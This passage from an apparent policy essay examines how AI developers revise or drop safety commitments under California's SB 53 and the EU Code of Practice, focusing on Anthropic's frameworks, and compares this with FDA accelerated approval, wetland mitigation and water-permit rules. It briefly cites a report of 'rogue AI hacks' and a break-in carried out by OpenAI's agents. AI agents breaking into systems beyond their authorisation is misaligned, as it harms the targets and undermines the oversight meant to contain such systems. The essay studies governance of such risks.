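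A developer could apparently drop a safeguard on 1 March, tell the public on 31 March and stay within the law. Its justification has to explain the change but doesn't have to name a replacement. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the security of model weights and the use of outside assessors, so a developer can't stop addressing one of them. But the developer only has to describe its approach to each subject, so a weaker approach would also meet the requirement.

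The duty to comply has more force. While a promise remains in the framework, the state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The law also forbids materially misleading statements about compliance, which could apply to a company that announced a replacement it hadn't switched on. The law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, and Anthropic might have relied on that exception for its statements about the bioweapons filters it wrongly believed were running.

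The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI imposes similar duties on companies that sign it. Meta declined to sign in 2025. The table draws on Zhu for the European rules.

| | California's SB 53 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Large frontier developers | Signatories |
| Account of a change | A justification | A changelog stating how and why the framework changed |
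| Deadline | Publication within 30 days | Update to the EU's AI Office within five business days |
| Regular review | At least once a year | At least every 12 months |
| Must a replacement be in force first? | No | No |

So far, the Californian duty hasn't visibly made revisions clearer. Zhu found that developers failed to identify 60% of material changes in revisions made before 2026 and 67% in later ones, though there were only eight revisions in total.

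As of early December 2026, California doesn't appear to have penalised anyone over a revision. Ziosi (2026) writes in *Trust but Verify* that the state is still deciding basic questions, such as which companies the law should cover and how detailed their frameworks should be. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law did not apply to the break-in by OpenAI's agents. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill before signing this law.

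### Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework

Anthropic has two safety frameworks. In December 2025 it published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53 and said the RSP would remain its "voluntary safety policy". The legal duty to comply therefore seems to apply mainly to the newer framework. Two months later, Anthropic removed the pause commitment from the voluntary policy.

The compliance framework covers some risks that the RSP does not. According to GovAI, version 3.0 of the RSP dropped radiological and nuclear risks and its references to cyber operations without explanation. The compliance framework had included all of these since December, and Anthropic still listed them among the framework's subjects in July 2026. Someone who read only the RSP would underestimate the range of risks the company assesses.

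Anthropic kept less of its old plan for security audits. The passage that Zhu treats as the plan's replacement mentions penetration testing, independent reviews and incident-response rehearsals. It doesn't mention the old plan's sample-based audits of whether controls work, or its regular report of the findings to management.

Outsiders also cannot confirm that this passage was in force when the old plan disappeared. Anthropic has published four versions of the compliance framework but withdrawn the first three, so Zhu could obtain only the version of 24 July 2026. The changelog records no change to the security section. If the changelog is complete, the passage dates from December and there was no interim gap, but outsiders cannot verify that it is.

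A more troubling revision came on 2 March 2026, six days after Anthropic dropped the pause commitment. The company revised the risk tiers in all four categories of its compliance framework to "better align with our evolving threat models and capability assessments". Without the earlier text, nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether the tiers became stricter or looser. Anthropic had written in December that SB 53 ensured that responsible companies' transparency practices "can't be abandoned quietly". It could quickly show how the tiers changed by restoring the old files.

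Calvin instead objects that the compliance framework is weaker than the RSP and has no binding provisions on models Anthropic uses internally. In Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei defends the framework as necessary for flexibility. SB 53 does require a developer to describe how it manages the risks of internal use and send the state regular summaries of its assessments. These disclosures give officials some warning, but they don't limit what the company does with the model.

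### Drugs approved before the final trial

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally wants evidence that a drug helps patients live longer or feel better. Since 1992 it has also offered accelerated approval, under which it accepts an indirect sign of benefit, such as a shrinking tumour, and the company promises to run a confirmatory trial afterwards. Patients with serious diseases get the drug sooner, but before a trial has confirmed that it helps them.

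Companies have often kept this promise, though frequently late. In 2022, the US health department's inspector general found that 104 of the 278 approvals granted under the programme by the end of 2021 still had unfinished trials. Of those 104, 35 had at least one trial past its original completion date.

Finishing a trial also doesn't mean the drug worked. In a 2024 *JAMA* study, Harvard researchers followed 46 uses of cancer drugs that had received accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017. Confirmatory trials had shown that patients lived longer or better for 20 of those uses, or 43%. Yet the FDA had converted 29 to full approval, sometimes based on another indirect measure. Companies had withdrawn ten, and seven were still unresolved.

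Removing a drug could take years even after its trial failed. The FDA approved Makena in 2011 to prevent premature births. In 2019, the confirmatory trial found no benefit, but the drug stayed on the market until 2023 while the company contested its withdrawal.

Congress reformed the programme in December 2022. The FDA can now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it approves a drug. Companies must report on the trial's progress about every six months, and the agency has a faster procedure for withdrawing approval.

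There was some evidence for starting the trial early. FDA officials had found that withdrawing a cancer drug took about four years if the trial was already running at approval and about seven if it wasn't. Better-prepared companies may have started earlier, but it is also quite convincing that patients are harder to recruit once they can get the drug anyway. AI developers face a similar problem, since staff have less reason to finish a replacement once the old rule no longer blocks a release.

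### Wetlands built to replace wetlands

Under the Clean Water Act, a builder who fills in a wetland usually has to restore or create another. The permits that the US Army Corps of Engineers issued between 1993 and 2000 required about 1.8 acres of new or restored wetland for every acre destroyed. But in 2001 the National Research Council concluded that the programme was not achieving its goal of no net loss, because builders often didn't do the required work or didn't meet the permit conditions.

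A study of 114 projects in Massachusetts found that 54% did not comply with state rules, and that in 22% nobody had tried to build the wetland. The government often didn't know when projects failed to comply. In 2005 the Government Accountability Office reviewed 89 permit files in which the Corps had required monitoring reports. Only 21 contained evidence that the Corps had received any.

Wetlands that do get built can still be worse than the originals. A 2012 analysis compared 621 restored and created wetlands around the world with natural ones. Even after a century, measures of their plant and animal life averaged 26% lower, and measures of functions such as storing carbon 23% lower. An inspector who counted only acres would have missed this, just as someone who counts only Risk Reports could miss a decline in protection.

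In 2008, the Corps and the Environmental Protection Agency adopted a rule that favours mitigation banks. A bank restores a wetland and earns credits as the site reaches agreed milestones, and builders buy those credits when they destroy wetlands elsewhere. Much of the replacement therefore exists before the loss. But the restored wetland may be far from the destroyed one, so it may protect different people from floods.

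### Forbidding the loss itself

US water law is stricter with factories and sewage plants. Since 1987, an anti-backsliding rule has generally barred regulators from giving a plant a weaker pollution limit when it renews its discharge permit. The plant can change its equipment freely, but it can't replace a pollution limit with a promise to publish more about its pollution.

Regulators can make exceptions for substantial changes to the plant, important new information, technical mistakes and events beyond the plant's control. They can also relax the limit for a plant that installed the required treatment, ran it properly and still missed the limit, but only to the level the plant achieved. Even then, they can't let the water fall below the quality standards.

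Anthropic could have made a reasonable case under some of these exceptions. Its discovery that capability thresholds were ambiguous looks like new information, and it could have called its rivals' behaviour an event beyond its control. The exception for failed attempts would have been harder to use, because Anthropic judged in advance that some ASL-4 requirements were out of reach, rather than building the safeguards and finding them inadequate. That judgement may have been right, but a regulator would probably have asked the company to show how far it could get.

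### A list of every change

Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change to a commitment and say whether each change strengthens or weakens it, so that readers can check the list against the text. Anyone could then point out a missing change as an error, which is harder with a justification because it can be truthful and still omit most of what changed. The AI Office already receives every update from the Code's signatories, so it could check their lists now.

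This is the easiest of the possible rules to follow, since Zhu would accept a redline, a copy of the text with every change marked, as compliance. That seems slightly too lenient, because a redline doesn't separate important edits from trivial ones or show whether a rule became stricter or weaker. Developers could hide a weakened safeguard among hundreds of punctuation changes.

The list would be more useful if the developer also named the replacement for each removed commitment, with a date, or said there was none. Readers would then rarely have to guess whether a new measure was meant to replace an old one. But a developer could list everything honestly and still remove any commitment it wanted to.

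### Replacement before removal

A stronger rule would keep the old commitment in force until its replacement was working. Under this rule, OpenAI would have had to show who was taking over the Superalignment team's research before closing the team. But a company might have to keep a harmful or useless commitment for months while it prepared a better one, so the rule would need an exception for urgent cases.

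The replacement also has to be good enough. Anthropic's first Risk Report would have met the timing condition, but a report is a poor substitute for a pause.

Anthropic accepts both conditions when the safeguard is a law. It wrote in its June 2026 policy proposal that Congress should not override state law unless the federal regime "meets or exceeds" the strongest measures in the proposal. The company's later draft bill seems to fall short of that standard. The principle is still good, and there seems to be no good reason to apply it only to governments.

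### Expiry dates and a return to the old rule

Some replacements take time to build, and a company may have a good reason to drop the old rule first. In that case, the permission to operate without the rule could expire. European regulators do something like this with conditional approvals for medicines, which last a year and need renewal. An AI developer could suspend a commitment for six months, and the old commitment would automatically return if the replacement wasn't in place by then.

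The deadline has force because the old safeguard returns automatically if the company misses it. Otherwise, the company may suffer only embarrassment. Renewals can still become routine under this rule.

A bigger problem is that some decisions can't be reversed. If Meta suspended a rule against releasing dangerous models and published a model's weights, restoring the rule would not retrieve the weights. Putting an expiry date on a suspension therefore suits safeguards such as monitoring or limits on internal use, which apply to models the company still controls. When suspending a safeguard would allow an irreversible step, the company has to put the replacement in place first.

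### An outside judge

Someone also has to decide whether a substitute is good enough. Payment-card assessors and aviation regulators already do this, and California may be creating organisations that could do it for AI. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) describes two new laws, AB 1405 and SB 813, that set up a state-recognised system of AI auditing, including independent verification organisations. Connecticut and Virginia have similar laws. None of these laws yet gives an auditor the power to keep an old commitment in force.

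A judge would need scarce experts and access to company secrets, and might become too friendly with the companies it depended on for fees. It would also be slow. METR's recent reviews took two months or more, and a company waiting for permission to fix a bad rule might find even that intolerable.

The judge might also come to prefer whatever is easy to count, as wetland regulators did with acres. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a good reason not to write a fixed list of acceptable substitutes into law, but a weaker objection to a judge who asks what danger the old rule addressed and whether the new measure addresses it about as well.

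### Will companies promise less?

Every one of these rules makes a commitment harder to withdraw, which gives companies a reason to word it vaguely or leave it out. The most cautious developers could bear the greatest burden because they have made the most promises, while a company that never promised to pause would have nothing to replace.

Anthropic's two frameworks are some evidence that this is already happening. Once California required developers to comply with a published framework, Anthropic wrote a separate one to meet that requirement and kept its more ambitious policy voluntary. There may be ordinary legal reasons for this, and the newer document is broader in some respects. But Amodei defended it on the grounds of flexibility, which a company would want to preserve if it expected regulators to hold it to what it wrote.

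GovAI worries about the opposite case, in which companies see Anthropic loosen its rules and loosen theirs without adding anything in return. Weak rules on removal therefore have drawbacks too. A promise that a company can drop at will may at first encourage other companies to promise more, but it gives the public little to rely on once keeping it becomes inconvenient.

A compromise would reserve the strict rules for a few commitments whose loss could be catastrophic or irreversible, and leave research goals like those in Anthropic's Roadmap easy to change. The law could also set a minimum level of protection that applies whether or not a company promises anything, as water quality standards do for factories. SB 53 lists the subjects a developer's framework must cover but sets no such minimum, so a developer that found its framework too binding could still comply by writing a weaker one.
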